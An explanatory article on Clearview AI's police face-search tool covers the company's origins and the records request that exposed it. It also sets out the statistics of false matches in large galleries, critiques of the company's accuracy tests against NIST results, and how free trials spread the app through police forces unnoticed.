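# Clearview AI, police face searches and the monitoring of a reporter's enquiries

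## What Clearview AI is and how it came to light

Clearview AI is a company based in New York that sells police forces and other government agencies a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photo of someone, and the software returns other photos of faces that look the same, with links to the web pages they came from. The company built its collection by scraping, or automatically copying, photos from websites without asking the people in them. Few people outside policing had heard of Clearview until January 2020, when the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill wrote about it. While Hill was investigating in late 2019, the company detected police officers searching for her face, phoned them and temporarily blocked the results.

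### Searching for a face

The term "facial recognition" covers two different operations. One confirms that a person is who they claim to be, using a single comparison. When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the software computes a face template, a list of numbers that can be used to compare faces, and checks it against the template the owner stored earlier. Passport gates work the same way. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, a 2023 radio interview, Hill describes arriving at Heathrow, where she laid her passport on a scanner and looked into a camera, and the gate matched her to the face print on the passport's chip.

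A face search, or one-to-many identification, compares one face with a large collection of photos to find out who it may be, without starting from a claimed identity. The photo the officer uploads is called the probe photo, and the collection is called the gallery. The person in the probe photo need not cooperate or even know about the search. Each photo in the gallery is another chance to pick out the wrong person, a problem discussed in the next section.

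A search gives police at best an investigative lead, which they must confirm with other evidence before they act on it. In one case that a Department of Homeland Security officer described to Hill, the search did not directly give the suspect's name. The officer had an image of child sexual abuse that had turned up in the account of a user in Syria. Investigators could tell, largely from the electrical outlets, that it was taken in the United States, but they could not identify the man or the child. A Clearview search of the man's face led to an Instagram photo of somebody else at a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas, with the suspect in the background behind a counter of workout supplements. The officer rang the supplements company to ask whether anyone there knew him. Investigators eventually found the man in Las Vegas and arrested him.

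### What police could search before

American police forces began experimenting with face searches in the early 2000s, well before 2019. Doktor, in *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment*, estimates that police have used them for roughly twenty years, though practical limits held back their use for most of that time. One limit was that police could search only mugshots and, in some places, state driver's licence photos. When Clearview took credit for an identification in New York, a police spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that detectives had instead used the department's ordinary method, comparing a still from a surveillance video with arrest photos that the department lawfully held. That method can only find people the police have already photographed.

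Software also limited the older systems. Hill describes them as largely a disappointment, uneven in accuracy across race, sex and age, and poor at matching a mugshot to a grainy picture from a cash machine.

Clearview changed the gallery most of all. It took photos from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Venmo, YouTube and many smaller sites. In *Your Face Belongs to Us*, an interview about her book of the same name, Hill told Hendrix (2023) that police could for the first time search a database "that had everybody in it". "Everybody" is an exaggeration, since a person with no photo online cannot turn up, but the gallery did include children, people living abroad and people who had never had any dealings with the police. The Las Vegas investigation shows how useful this was to detectives. In sales slides for police, Clearview AI (2021) describes what is probably the same case and says the agents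 had already searched the criminal databases open to them and found nothing.

According to the slides, the gallery held 2.8 billion images in October 2019. By 2023 the figure was 30 billion, and by 2026 the company claimed more than 70 billion. These figures count photos, and one person can appear in many of them. In one search on Hill, the company found about 160 pictures of her, including a Washington street scene in which she was a passer-by in profile. She recognised herself in that picture only by a coat she had bought in a vintage shop in Tokyo.

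How much of this was a technical advance is debatable. The experts whom Hill consulted in 2019 assumed that an unknown start-up must have made some breakthrough, but her later reporting suggested that larger companies had already built similar tools and withheld them. Google had discussed one as early as 2011, and its then chairman, Eric Schmidt, called it the one technology the company had built and decided to hold back. Facebook engineers had rigged a smartphone to the brim of a baseball cap so that it called out the name of whoever the wearer looked at, but Facebook did not release it either. At a federal workshop that Hill had attended years earlier, industry representatives, officials and privacy advocates agreed that nobody should release an application for identifying strangers. The materials for one were still easy to get, because websites did little to protect their photos and programmers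 freely shared face-recognition code. Hill calls what Clearview did "ethical arbitrage", meaning that it profited from doing what richer companies had declined to do. That is probably most of the explanation, but officers told her that the app coped with hats, glasses and averted faces where their older systems had failed, so they at least noticed a difference in the software as well as in the number of photos.

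### From SmartCheckr to Clearview

The technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, grew up in Australia, left college at nineteen and moved to San Francisco in 2007. He made quizzes for Facebook, which had just opened its site to outside developers, then iPhone games, then an app that added Donald Trump's hair to people's photos. By Hill's account, he was looking for the next app that would catch on, and face recognition had improved a great deal, partly because people had put so many labelled photos of themselves online.

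Ton-That moved to New York around 2015 and began to associate with people on the far right, among them Charles Johnson, who ran a combative conservative news site. The two went to the Republican National Convention together in 2016 and there met Peter Thiel, the technology investor, who later became their first backer. In 2017 they started a company called SmartCheckr with Richard Schwartz, a former adviser to the New York mayor Rudy Giuliani. The founders moved its assets into a new company, Clearview AI, the same year. Johnson's role is disputed. In a court filing of May 2020, Clearview AI named only Ton-That and Schwartz as co-founders, with Ton-That managing information technology and Schwartz managing sales. Other accounts count Johnson as a founder of both companies.

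The politics of the early circle influenced the early product. In a border security sales pitch to the Hungarian government, Ton-That wrote that the founders had used the technology to keep anti-fascist activists out of the DeploraBall, a party in Washington for Trump's inauguration. The pitch offered a version tuned to pick out people with ties to the financier George Soros and his Open Society Foundations. It is the plainest early evidence that the founders saw a use for the tool against political opponents as well as criminals. Ton-That has since told Hill that he is apolitical and no longer holds his old views.

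Clearview's founders first approached hotels, grocery shops, property companies and wealthy individuals rather than police, and gave the app to possible investors to try. John Catsimatidis, who owns the Gristedes supermarkets in New York, tested it on people stealing Häagen-Dazs ice cream. He did not install it in his shops, but he kept the app on his phone, and when his daughter came into a restaurant with a man he did not know, he had a waiter photograph the couple to find out who the man was. The founders turned to police almost by accident, after a property company asked its security executive, who had worked for the New York Police Department, to vet the app. He liked it enough to introduce them to his old colleagues. Clearview had already begun trying its software on crimes in late 2018, by running faces from news reports and passing on the results as tips.

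Early investors, including Thiel and the firm Kirenaga Partners, put in about $8.4 million. Clearview raised another $8.6 million in 2020 and $30 million in 2021. In December 2024 Schwartz and an investor, Hal Lambert, became joint chief executives and Ton-That became president. Ton-That resigned two months later but kept a seat on the board. Amos Kyler is chief executive as of 2026. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that would follow a face search with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates.

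Besides scraping photos from the web, Clearview signed a contract in mid-2019 to buy 690 million arrest records and 390 million arrest photos from a firm called Investigative Consultant, Inc. The contract was worth nearly a million dollars, and the data covered all fifty states and included home addresses and social security numbers. The arrest photos would have been about a seventh as many as the pictures Clearview already claimed to have copied from the web. The two companies later disagreed about whether the data was useful, and in 2024 an arbitrator ordered the seller to return the money. *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*, a 404 Media article by Freddy Martinez, made the contract public. Martinez had also played a large part in first making the company known.

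### The Atlanta records

In the summer of 2019, Martinez was a policy analyst at Open the Government, a transparency group. The group was working with MuckRock, a site that helps people file public records requests and publishes the answers, to ask the country's largest police departments what face-recognition software they used. Martinez sent the request to Atlanta on 2 July under Georgia's Open Records Act. *Facial Recognition* (Martinez, 2019) asked for contracts, invoices, marketing material, training records, policies and any evidence of accuracy, going back to January 2017. It named three products, Rekognition, Face++ and FaceFirst. Martinez had never heard of Clearview, but the request also covered "any other company" that provided such services to the department or was under consideration, and that included Clearview.

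Atlanta police took four months to answer, although the request cited a statutory deadline of three business days. MuckRock's system sent repeated automatic reminders. When the department replied, it passed the request to its public affairs unit as though a journalist had asked for a comment, and Martinez had to write back that he wanted records. The department sent them on 8 November. The reminders continued after that, and the unit's director complained that they wasted the department's time.

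The records included a 26-page PDF about Clearview AI, a company that claimed to have scraped billions of photos, including from social media, and to be selling access to hundreds of law enforcement agencies. Martinez found little about the company online. The file also contained a legal memo marked "Privileged & Confidential" by Paul Clement, who now represented Clearview. Clement had argued the federal government's cases before the Supreme Court as solicitor general under George W. Bush.

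Clement's memo was meant to reassure police. *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it*, an excerpt from Hill's book, quotes passages in which he wrote that more than 200 agencies were already using the tool. He said he had tried it with lawyers at his firm and "found that it returns fast and accurate search results". He concluded that agencies using Clearview for its "intended purpose" violated neither the federal Constitution nor "relevant existing state biometric and privacy laws".

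Clement was answering a customer's question about whether an officer could get into trouble for running a search. The conclusion Hill quotes does not settle whether the company could lawfully copy the photos and compute face templates from them. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), for example, requires companies to get consent before collecting face templates, and much of the later litigation was brought under it. Because Clement's assurance depends on officers using the product for its intended purpose, it also doesn't cover an officer who looks up a neighbour or a reporter. The lawyers' trial of their client's product does not establish its accuracy, and Hill gives no sign that they counted the errors.

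Although the memo was nominally confidential, Clearview used it as sales material. The company's slides for police include a page on Clement's opinion and refer to the full memo as "Attachment A". The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Clearview AI at the Wellesley PD* reports that the same document was in the files of a suburban department where one officer had signed up for a free trial. Sending the memo to public bodies put it within reach of anyone who filed a records request, which Clearview seems not to have considered.

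### Looking for the company

Hill had just joined the Times when the email reached her in November 2019, in a hotel room in Switzerland. She was six months pregnant and thought she had three months to investigate. On Fresh Air she described her source only as a public records researcher who had got the PDF from the Atlanta police, which fits Martinez. She was doubtful at first because start-ups often promise more than they can do, and Clearview claimed 98.6 per cent accuracy for a product that the industry had agreed not to build.

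The company was hard to find. Its website was very basic, with a slogan about artificial intelligence for a better world and an office address a few blocks from the Times building. Hill walked to the address and found no such building. On LinkedIn the company had one employee, a man named John Good with two connections, whose profile looked fake to her. He never answered her message. She called everyone she could find who seemed connected to the company, and nobody called back. A false address and an apparently false employee are harder to put down to carelessness than a basic website, particularly when the firm was sending glossy slides to police departments across the country.

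So Hill went to the customers instead. Police officers who had used the app told her that it worked better than anything they had used before.

The Times published her article on Saturday 18 January 2020, under the headline "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It". MuckRock's *This week's FOIA Roundup* credits the records from the joint project with inspiring the investigation. By then Martinez had sent further requests to police in Gainesville, Florida, and Clifton, New Jersey. MuckRock published its own account of what the departments had released, with a guide for readers who wanted to ask their local police the same questions.

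## How a face search works and how far its results can be trusted

The officers who praised Clearview to Hill judged it by the suspects it had helped them find. To know how far to trust it, they also needed to know how many wrong people it picked out, which an officer using a phone app can't easily count. That number depends on the software, the gallery, the probe photo and a setting the vendor controls.

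### From a web page to a list of photos

Before an officer opens the app, Clearview's software has already scraped photos from the web and stored each one with the address of its page. Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland (2020), told Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in a March letter that the company did not match photos with names and collected no metadata beyond what came with a photo. But the page often gives the person's name, as a LinkedIn profile does.

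The software then finds the faces in each photo, straightens them, and runs each one through a neural network that turns it into a face template. Engineers train such a network on large numbers of labelled photos until two pictures of the same person produce nearly the same list of numbers and pictures of different people produce different lists. No single number measures a simple feature such as the width of a nose. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face-recognition software, publishes a report card on each algorithm. The card for the version Clearview submitted in June 2024 lists a template size of 2,048 bytes and a computing time of about 0.8 seconds per template. At that size, the templates of 70 billion photos with one face each would fit on fewer than ten large hard disks. But one processor working alone at that speed would need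 about 1,700 years to compute them, so the company has to spread the job over many machines.

When an officer uploads a probe photo, the software computes a template for it in the same way. If several people are in the picture, the officer chooses which face to search for, according to a test report that Ekeland (2020) sent Markey in May. The software then compares the new template with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treating each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. For templates a and b, each with n numbers:

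cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

The top of the fraction is large when the two lists are high and low in the same places. Dividing by the bottom cancels out the overall size of the numbers, so only their pattern counts and the result always lies between −1 and 1. For example, the toy templates (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) score 8/9, or about 0.89, while (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) score 0. Clearview may use a different formula. Vendors give NIST their algorithms as sealed software, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* doesn't describe how they work inside.

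Comparing the probe with every template in turn is slow when the gallery holds billions of them. Engineers usually build an index that groups similar templates together, so that each search examines only the groups most likely to contain a match. This method, called approximate nearest-neighbour search, occasionally skips the group that contains the right face.

The NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, distinguishes two policies for how many candidate photos an officer sees. Under the first, the system returns a fixed number, say eight, however low their scores. Under the second, it returns only photos that score above the match threshold, which may mean none. Clearview follows the second policy, but an officer whose search returns nothing can try again with a lower threshold. In Grother's illustration, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and a second search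 at 42 returns two leads with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. This helps an officer who has a poor photo, but it also relaxes the standard in cases where the software has found no good match.

In 2019, according to the company, users had no such choice. The test report has the confidence level "fixed at 99.6%" for everybody. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that similarity scores are not probabilities, so this doesn't mean a 99.6 per cent chance that the photo shows the right person. Each developer picks its own scale, which can change between versions. On Clearview's 2024 card, the threshold that produced one false alarm per thousand searches for men aged 30 to 45 was 0.46. The 99.6 may come from a benchmark that Clearview ran in 2018, in which its software found the right face 99.6 per cent of the time. If so, someone mistook a hit rate for a threshold,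 and the figure doesn't show how alike two faces must be before the app presents them as a match.

The officer gets a set of photos and links, and has to compare the faces by eye, open the pages and look for anything that confirms or rules out the person. People are worse at comparing faces than they tend to think. Grother reproduces results from a 2018 experiment by Phillips and colleagues that tested professional face examiners and "super-recognisers", people unusually good at recognising faces. The two groups did about equally well, but individuals within each varied widely. Grother rates software far above humans at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when the human is tired, rushed, untrained or looking at people from an unfamiliar ethnic group. Humans may do better than software with people they know well, with twins and siblings, and at ruling someone out by a small feature that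 appears in only one of the photos.

An officer checking a Clearview result is normally looking at a stranger. The software has also picked the few faces, from billions, that most resemble the suspect, so even a wrong candidate is likely to look like the right person.

### The arithmetic of false matches

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of two different people that score at or above the threshold. If every comparison carries the same risk, the number of false matches to expect from one search is:

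expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate

Grother gives the example of a casino that keeps photos of 500 known cheats and uses software that wrongly matches one pair in a million. Each honest visitor has about a one in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino gets about five false alarms.

Clearview's gallery is millions of times larger than the casino's. If its software were a thousand times stricter and wrongly matched only one pair in a billion, a search of the 2.8 billion images the company held in October 2019 would return about 2.8 photos of the wrong person on average. A search of 70 billion would return about 70.

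Under the same assumptions, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search returns at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false match rate and N is the gallery size. This is because a search avoids false matches only if every comparison does. If f is one in a billion, the chance is about 94 per cent with 2.8 billion photos. With 70 billion, a false match is practically certain.

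The 2024 NIST report card suggests that a false match rate of one in a billion is somewhat optimistic. NIST set the threshold so that 0.3 per cent of searches for people not in a gallery of 1.6 million still returned someone. Dividing 0.003 by 1.6 million gives a false match rate of about 1.9 per billion, nearly twice the rate assumed here. Clearview can set a higher threshold in its live service, and probably does. But to keep the chance of any false match to 1 per cent when searching 70 billion photos, it would need a rate of about one in 7 trillion. A stricter threshold also rejects more photos of the right person, and it is hard to tell how many from NIST's card, because its largest gallery holds 12 million people.

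These sums treat each comparison as independent, but the gallery contains many photos of the same people. Anyone who looks enough like Hill to match one of her 160 or so pictures would probably match others. In an extreme case, each person in a gallery of 2.8 billion photos would have exactly ten, and either all ten would match or none would. The average would still be 2.8 false matches per search, but they would come in groups of ten, so the chance of getting any would fall from 94 to about 24 per cent.

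The sums also assume that every pair of people has the same risk of a false match, which is not true of relatives. By Grother's figures, about 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins and 2.4 per cent are fraternal twins, and face-recognition software has trouble telling many of them apart. Finally, the formula assumes that the software scores each gallery photo separately and compares the score with a fixed threshold. According to NIST, most algorithms do this, but a significant minority do not, and some of these keep the number of false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows. If Clearview's live service works this way, the figures of 2.8 and 70 are both too high.

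This matters most when the person in the probe photo is missing from the gallery, because every photo the search returns then shows the wrong person. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that case at 100 per cent. If the system always returns eight candidates, the human reviewer has to reject all eight. A system with a threshold can correctly return nothing, though an officer who hopes for a lead may then lower the threshold. When the suspect is in the gallery, the suspect's own photos normally score highest and lookalikes rank below them. When the suspect is absent, the best lookalike ranks first, and the officer can't tell from the ranking whether the suspect is in the gallery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases by March 2026 in which American police had wrongly arrested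 someone after a face-recognition error.

Adding photos to the gallery therefore increases the number of strangers who might match, but it also makes the person sought more likely to be in the gallery. The Las Vegas investigation is an example of the second effect.

### The test on 834 legislators

In its early years, Clearview's main evidence of accuracy was a test from October 2019. The year before, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run photos of all 535 members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition software, against a gallery of 25,000 arrest photos. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour. Clearview's report criticised the ACLU for using the software's default confidence level of 80 per cent, when Amazon recommended 95 per cent for police work. It then described running "the same test" on Clearview.

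The test covered Congress and the legislatures of California and Texas, 834 people in all. The testers sent a publicly available headshot of each person to Clearview's software, which searched all 2.8 billion images, and kept the two highest-ranked results. Three panellists then judged, by eye or by opening the web page, whether the photos showed the right person. The panellists were Jonathan Lippman, a former chief judge of New York State, Nicholas Cassimatis, who had run Samsung's AI research in North America, and Aaron Renn, an urban-policy writer who had worked in technology consulting. They found no errors and rated the software "100% accurate" across all racial and demographic groups. One Texas legislator's results included arrest photos, which turned out to be genuine.

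The two tests measured nearly opposite things, despite the report's description. Presumably few members of Congress had a photo in the ACLU's gallery of arrests, so the ACLU was measuring how often the software picks out a stranger when the right person isn't there. Clearview searched for people who were almost certainly in its gallery and measured how often it found them. Its test therefore cannot show what happens when the suspect is absent, which is when a search can do the most harm.

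Checking only the top two results made the test easier still. Politicians are photographed so often that the gallery might have held fifty pictures of one senator. All fifty would normally rank above any lookalike, so the panel would never have seen the lookalikes. At a false match rate of one in a billion, the average search would have returned nearly three photos of strangers, and the software would still have scored 100 per cent. The testers also took their probe photos from public sources, and Clearview copies the public web, so some of the top results may have been the same headshots that the testers uploaded. I would expect a careful test to remove such duplicates, but nothing in the report suggests that the testers did.

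The probe photos were also posed, well-lit portraits taken from the front, whereas a detective may have only a still from a camera above a shop counter. Even with no errors on 834 portraits, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.36 per cent, by the statistical rule of thumb that a test of n cases with no errors is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. For a group of 50 legislators, the limit is 6 per cent. The panel published no breakdown by group, so its finding of equal accuracy has little support. It called its work independent, but Ekeland wrote in the March letter that Clearview had conducted the test itself.

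### MegaFace and the NIST tests

Ekeland also told Markey that Clearview had scored 99.6 per cent on MegaFace, a public benchmark from the University of Washington with a million photos of more than 690,000 people. Clearview ran the test internally in late 2018. The score is the share of searches in which the software picked the right face out of a million others. By Ekeland's account, the only major company with a higher score was the Chinese firm SenseTime, with 99.8 per cent. MegaFace was a harder and more standard test than the one on legislators, but it too searched only for people who were in the gallery, and police were already searching a gallery 2,800 times larger.

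Clearview first submitted software to NIST in 2021. That October it placed among the top ten of about 300 algorithms at one-to-one comparison, the kind passport gates perform. The result is good evidence that its templates were among the best available, but it doesn't measure a search or cover the app officers had been using until then. Ton-That said the company was still "in the process of rolling out the algorithm tested by NIST", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. In November Clearview also entered the one-to-many test, which does measure searches, and ranked near the top, with SenseTime first, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*.

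The 2024 algorithm is the latest for which NIST's results are at hand, in a copy of the card from March 2026. The table gives its miss rates, the share of searches that failed to find a person who was in the gallery of 1.6 million people. In the first pair of columns, a search is a miss if the right person was not the top result. The second pair uses a threshold strict enough that only 0.3 per cent of searches for people not in the gallery return anyone.

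| Probe photo | Missed, no threshold | Rank | Missed, strict threshold | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal mugshot | 0.08% | 66 of 547 | 0.23% | 84 of 547 |
| Webcam | 0.74% | 66 of 509 | 1.70% | 72 of 507 |
| Profile view | 4.42% | 20 of 478 | 12.87% | 40 of 477 |
| Border crossing | 0.12% | 20 of 429 | 0.64% | 59 of 428 |
| Kiosk | 4.91% | 58 of 380 | 6.61% | 31 of 380 |

Clearview ranked sixty-sixth, but the ranking lists several versions from many developers and the gap to the top is small. The best algorithm missed 0.04 per cent of frontal mugshots and Clearview's missed 0.08. The type of photo makes far more difference than the vendor. With the strict threshold, Clearview's software missed about one frontal mugshot in 430 and one profile view in eight. NIST has since updated its ranking, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a competitor, announced top results in a new edition in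 August, so Clearview's position may have changed.

NIST's figures are much better evidence than Clearview's own tests, because NIST chooses the photos and keeps them secret. But NIST tests software that vendors send in, and never searches Clearview's gallery of web pictures or uses the threshold in Clearview's app. NIST's test gallery is also far smaller, with 1.6 million people compared with Clearview's 70 billion photos.

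### Differences by race, sex and age

In 2019 NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested worked better for some groups than for others. According to Grother's summary, false matches were more common among women, among East Asians and Africans, and among the old and the very young. The size of the gap varied greatly between algorithms.

False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm from another vendor, Innovatrics, tested at a single fixed threshold, had a false match rate of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Headline accuracy figures can hide such differences. Ton-That greeted the 2021 NIST result by claiming "greater than 99 percent accuracy across all demographics", but an error rate of one in 200 also fits that description,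 and it is 80 times as high as one in 16,000.

NIST has also measured these differences between groups in searches. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were absent from the gallery returned a false match about 200 times as often as searches for European women. With another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the European one, and a third kept the rates for all groups within a factor of three. NIST's explanation of these figures doesn't name the algorithms, so the figures can't be attributed to Clearview. Part of the gap for East Asian women comes from the gallery, which held 94,115 of them and only 27,994 women from Eastern Europe, so an East Asian woman had more chances to match someone.

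Grother separates the two causes with a made-up example. A gallery contains 20,000 people from one group, whose members falsely match one another once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from a second group, whose rate is one in 10 million. Police run 1,000 searches for absent people from each group. They get about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, although the second group has four times as many people in the gallery. If police also search for the first group more often, the gap in absolute numbers grows.

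There is less evidence about Clearview. In a note beside the company's 2024 results, NIST says that women typically get more false alarms than men, except in their teens. Clearview claimed equal accuracy across groups in 2019, but no published breakdown supports this. A fair estimate for the live service would need its false match rate for each group and the make-up of its gallery. Markey (2023) asked the company in November 2023 whether it audited its results for such disparities. The gaps don't seem to be a fixed property of faces. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, which suggests that the choice of training photos matters.

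Missed matches, by contrast, depend strongly on the quality of the photo, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, and on how much a face has changed. Teenagers are harder to find years later because their faces change quickly. In a criminal investigation, a missed match may spare the person in the probe photo, while a false match brings somebody else into the case.

### Blurred, tilted and tiny faces

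Software has become very good at matching difficult photos. In a 2026 demonstration, Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched for it with other photos of himself, using ten algorithms. The algorithms ranked him first, with high scores, from pictures that included one in shadow, one taken from the side and a 2021 driving licence. Most or all of them failed on a few of his photos. The demonstration covered only one man's face, but the results fit what officers told Hill about Clearview.

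Poor photos can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows a face in an image of 32 by 24 pixels that got a high score against a photo of a different person. A basic passport image has 640 by 480. He warns that when software receives a picture unlike those it was built for, the false match rate can rise at a threshold that works well for ordinary photos. Turning the head away from the camera also raises the rates of both false and missed matches. A police search with a tiny, blurred face from a security camera may therefore return a high-scoring match to the wrong person.

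Ekeland told Markey in 2020 that Clearview's training materials listed very low-resolution probe photos among the reasons for missing or inaccurate matches. Markey argued in his 2023 letter that NIST's tests were not designed to replicate real-world conditions. He asked whether Clearview had tested its system on low-quality probe photos and with poorly trained users, and whether an independent auditor had done the testing.

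## How the app spread through police forces

Clearview won its early users by giving individual officers free accounts, counting on those who liked the app to persuade their departments to pay. Hendrix, talking to Hill, compared this to how Dropbox, the file-storage service, spread through offices. One officer told Hill that many vendors offer police free trials. But an officer could start using Clearview within minutes, without a supervisor knowing, and the company pressed its users to recruit others.

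### Offers in officers' inboxes

Clearview advertised through services that police already read. On 9 July 2019 CrimeDex, which circulates crime alerts among investigators, sent subscribers in every American state and Canadian province an alert headed "How To Solve More Crimes Instantly With Facial Identification". It compared Clearview to Google Search and linked to a free trial. CrimeDex's staff added a note saying that they rarely allowed vendors to advertise through alerts, but had made an exception because the service had already solved numerous cases for them. They attached the same note to another Clearview alert in November. Ton-That told BuzzFeed News that Clearview paid for marketing on CrimeDex.

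That autumn the trade outlets PoliceOne, Officer.com and POLICE Magazine emailed similar offers to their readers. One of these advertisements, Clearview AI's *How To Solve Crimes Instantly with Face Search* (2019), promised 30 days of unlimited searches with "no strings attached" and an app that took a minute to install.

The emails that Clearview AI (2020) sent to a detective in Massachusetts show what happened after an officer responded. He received an invitation at 1.02 pm on 15 July 2019, six days after the first CrimeDex alert. A minute later he received a link to confirm his address and a message with three tips. The first was to search a lot and try to reach 100 searches. The second was to send in the names and email addresses of colleagues, whom the company would sign up too. The third was to put Clearview in touch with whoever handled procurement if he liked the product at the end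 of the trial.

A disclaimer beneath the tips stated that results were "indicative and not definitive" and that Clearview made no guarantee of accuracy. The advertisements that autumn ranked the app first in the world for accuracy.

Clearview sent similar messages to officers all over the country. Biometric Update reports that a Seattle officer received the advice about 100 searches in September 2019. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Developer Told Cops To Test Out The Software* reports that in November a police lieutenant in Green Bay, Wisconsin, got an email suggesting that he take a selfie, try friends and family, and "run wild" with his searches. The Massachusetts detective received the same suggestion in January 2020. Clearview AI's *Can you get to 100 searches with Clearview?* (2020) reached a Massachusetts sheriff's office on 18 January, the day the Times published Hill's article.

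In that email the company said that investigators who ran more than 100 searches had the best chance of solving crimes, and that "it's a numbers game". Officers who search more will find more suspects, but they may also have more cases. Every extra search also risks a false match, and the officers got no warning of that. In July 2019 Clearview also advised a New York officer to repeat failed searches after a week or a month, because it was adding millions of photos a day. If the suspect had no photo online, any match in the larger gallery would be the wrong person.

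Officers also recommended the app to one another. A crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, tried it on a colleague's advice and then found that a detective in the same department was already using it. An instructor at a National Guard training centre in Washington State signed up without permission and added the app to a course open to federal, state, local and tribal police. Police could also get results without an account. According to MuckRock, officers in several places ran searches for other forces. The Illinois secretary of state's office ran nearly 8,900 searches and told BuzzFeed News that they were to help other agencies.

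### Why purchasing rules did not catch it

When a police department buys software, it may have to invite bids, have a lawyer read the contract, get the money approved and pay an invoice. In some cities the council also votes on the purchase. These steps usually leave a record, and each gives someone outside the investigating unit a chance to ask what the product does. An officer can use a free trial without going through any of them.

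In Chula Vista, California, a police captain told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that officers could not sign up for a tool like Clearview on their own. He later found that a few of them had done so in 2019, to investigate threats against schools. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it", he said. Tacoma police in Washington State also denied using Clearview at first, then discovered that one officer had run nearly 800 searches during a year-long free trial. In all, 69 public bodies denied using Clearview and then found that their staff had used it. The first denials were probably honest, since a department that hasn't bought a product has little reason to think its staff are using it.

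Officers could also keep using the trial after their city banned face recognition. In August 2019 a police officer in Alameda, California, warned Schwartz that getting a paid contract approved would be "an uphill battle". Schwartz wrote back asking whether officials would let politics keep the officer from a life-saving tool. The city voted to ban face recognition that December, but its officers, who did not need city money for the trial, kept using Clearview until at least February 2020.

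Free trials also leave few records for the public to find. Martinez came across Clearview because Atlanta was buying face-recognition software and had a file on the bidders. The same request to a city whose officers had only trial accounts might have turned up no contract or invoice.

When departments did pay, the price was low. Atlanta paid $6,000 for three one-year licences, while Veritone, another bidder, asked $42,000 and the Japanese company NEC asked $75,000 a year for five years. According to BuzzFeed News, police in Wyomissing, Pennsylvania, paid $1,000 for a licence, and Chicago paid $49,875 for two years' access for 30 people, or about $830 a person each year. Many American cities require competitive bids or a council vote only above a certain sum, so a purchase of a few thousand dollars may need neither. Clearview could probably charge so little because it had copied its photos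 from the web rather than paying for them, and because each extra user cost it very little.

After March 2020, Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for a trial and asked each agency to appoint an administrator to monitor use. In 2021, Utah's legislature passed a bill that bars state agencies from accepting free trials of this kind.

### The company's count and the stolen list

Clearview claimed in its advertisements that more than 120 agencies had used the app or were using it in July 2019, more than 400 in October and more than 500 in November, and it told the Times in January 2020 that the number exceeded 600. Its wording was that agencies "have used" the app or were "already using" it, and it did not say how many paid. That January, BuzzFeed News searched GovSpend, a database of government contracts, and found 12 deals with police departments. The database may be missing some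 purchases, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the 600 agencies were on trials. Ton-That would not discuss clients.

On 26 February 2020 the company confirmed to Fortune (2020) that hackers had stolen its entire client list. The ACLU (2020) said the next day that someone had reportedly obtained the list through a security flaw. In his March letter to Markey, Ekeland said the hackers had taken the names of client organisations and the number of accounts and searches for each, but no photos or face templates.

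BuzzFeed News published an analysis of Clearview's client logs the day after the company's admission. It had received the logs from a source it did not name. They also included the date of each organisation's last search, which Ekeland's description did not mention. Either he left something out or the reporters obtained their copy another way. Ekeland told the reporters that the material contained "numerous inaccuracies" but did not list them. BuzzFeed said it had authenticated the logs.

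The logs listed about 2,900 institutions. BuzzFeed counted only those with at least one account and one search, which left 2,228 in 27 countries, with nearly 500,000 searches between them. For six of the largest or best-documented users, the reporters published the numbers of searches and accounts, and searches per account give a rough idea of how heavily people used the app.

| Organisation | Searches | Accounts | Searches per account | Payment |
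|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Police Department | over 11,000 | over 30 | about 370 | None |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | over 8,000 | about 60 | about 130 | Paid pilot |
| Customs and Border Protection | almost 7,500 | nearly 280 | about 27 | None |
| Toronto Police Service | over 3,400 | about 150 | about 23 | None |
| Kohl's, a department store chain | over 2,000 | 11 | about 180 | None reported |
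| Chicago Police Department | over 1,500 | 30 | about 50 | $49,875 for two years |

Whether an agency paid for the app is a poor guide to how much the agency used it. The heaviest user on the list paid nothing and ran far more searches than Chicago, which paid. ICE's status was unclear because the logs listed it as a paying customer, while its spokesperson described a paid pilot with no formal contract yet signed.

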